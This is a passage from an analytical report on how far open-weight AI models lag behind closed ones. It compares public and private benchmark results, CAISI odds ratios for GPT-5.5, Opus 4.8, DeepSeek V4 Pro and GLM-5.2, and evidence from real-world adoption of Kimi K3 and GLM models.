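| Agent tasks | Terminal-Bench and three others: 4.8–6 months (Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, 2026) | METR, horizons of 20 to 50 minutes: 4.3–8.4 months (R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025) |

The lag seems to depend more on the column than on the row in the table. It is longer for private questions than for public ones, while METR's range overlaps with the public agent tests. But the entries cover different models and dates, and R1 came out when the lag was unusually short, so the table can't show how much of any difference comes from the test.

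The 17-benchmark study has much more data, but most of the benchmarks in both its public and private groups consist of questions or puzzles, so format can't explain most of the four-month difference between the groups. The secrecy of the private tests might explain it, but those tests are also newer and generally harder, and hosting faults may have lowered some open-weight scores.

CAISI's results allow a fairer comparison because the same tester ran the same models on all four kinds of test. CAISI reports scores rather than lags in months. The table shows the closed model's odds of success divided by the open-weight model's, which reduces the distortion near the maximum score. A value of 1 means the two models tied.

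| Benchmark | Kind of test | GPT-5.5 against DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 against GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 against GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public questions | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public agent tasks | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Private puzzles | 4.4 | – | – |
| PortBench | Private agent tasks | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag behind GPT-5.5 seems to depend on whether a test is private, not on its format. The lag is much larger on both private tests than on either public one, and it is almost the same on the two private tests despite their different formats.

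The pattern changes when GLM-5.2 is compared with Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 ties with Opus 4.8 on GPQA and trails it by the same factor on the public and private agent tests, as expected if the lag depended on a test's format and not on whether the test was private. The pattern changes because Opus 4.8 is much better than GPT-5.5 at SWE-bench Verified and worse at PortBench. Since the conclusion reverses when one closed model replaces another, it is not a reliable finding about open-weight models.

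The subject of the test also matters. CAISI's security puzzles are public, but GPT-5.5's odds of solving one were about five times V4 Pro's, a larger ratio than on either private test. This figure is rough because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the puzzles.

Secrecy explains the data better than format does, but the data aren't sufficient to settle the question. A proper test would need several benchmarks of each kind, matched for subject and difficulty. To turn scores into lags, it would also need results for closed models going back at least a year. NIST reports that CAISI, its AI center, ran R1 and R1-0528 on 19 public and private benchmarks in a 2025 evaluation. These results are promising because METR had measured both models' time horizons. But the closed models in the evaluation, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, were all released after R1, so their scores can't be used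 to calculate how far R1 trailed.

### Real use

Open-weight models may do worse in real use than even private benchmarks suggest, and the 17-benchmark study describes this as probably true. Developers train on the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks, especially tasks that a program can check, and private benchmarks contain those too. If open-weight developers depend more on such training, their models will be weaker on work unlike any benchmark.

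Some evidence for this comes from how people choose models. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the agent tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They said that Anthropic's products around the model are better and that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Only the second reason concerns the model itself. Moonshot also ran its benchmarks at the highest effort setting, and thezvi points out that this typically uses many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol would on similar tests. Users who choose a lower setting to save time or money may get worse results than the published scores suggest.

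Even so, thezvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a best guess of six. That is much longer than its lag on the Artificial Analysis index but close to its lag on Epoch AI's index. thezvi also quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who found Kimi K3 about as good in coding sessions as the best public models of early 2026, which were roughly four to six months old. These judgments suggest that the benchmarks showing the shortest lags understate the true lag, but not that every benchmark does.

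People also started using open-weight models for serious work in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Claude a commercial success. By August, Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that went through OpenAI's developer API at the end of March.

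Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after introducing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Price was probably not the only attraction, since the model was only modestly cheaper per token than the leading closed models. But the pause also shows how little capacity Moonshot had, and some customers may only have wanted to try a much-discussed model.

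Adoption is good evidence that open-weight models are useful for real work, but it doesn't measure how far behind they are. A customer may be satisfied with a model that matches the best closed models of a year ago, particularly if they can run it on their own machines. Token counts are also misleading when one model needs more tokens than another for the same job. Measuring the lag on real work would require giving people the same jobs with new open-weight models and older closed ones, without telling them which model they were using.
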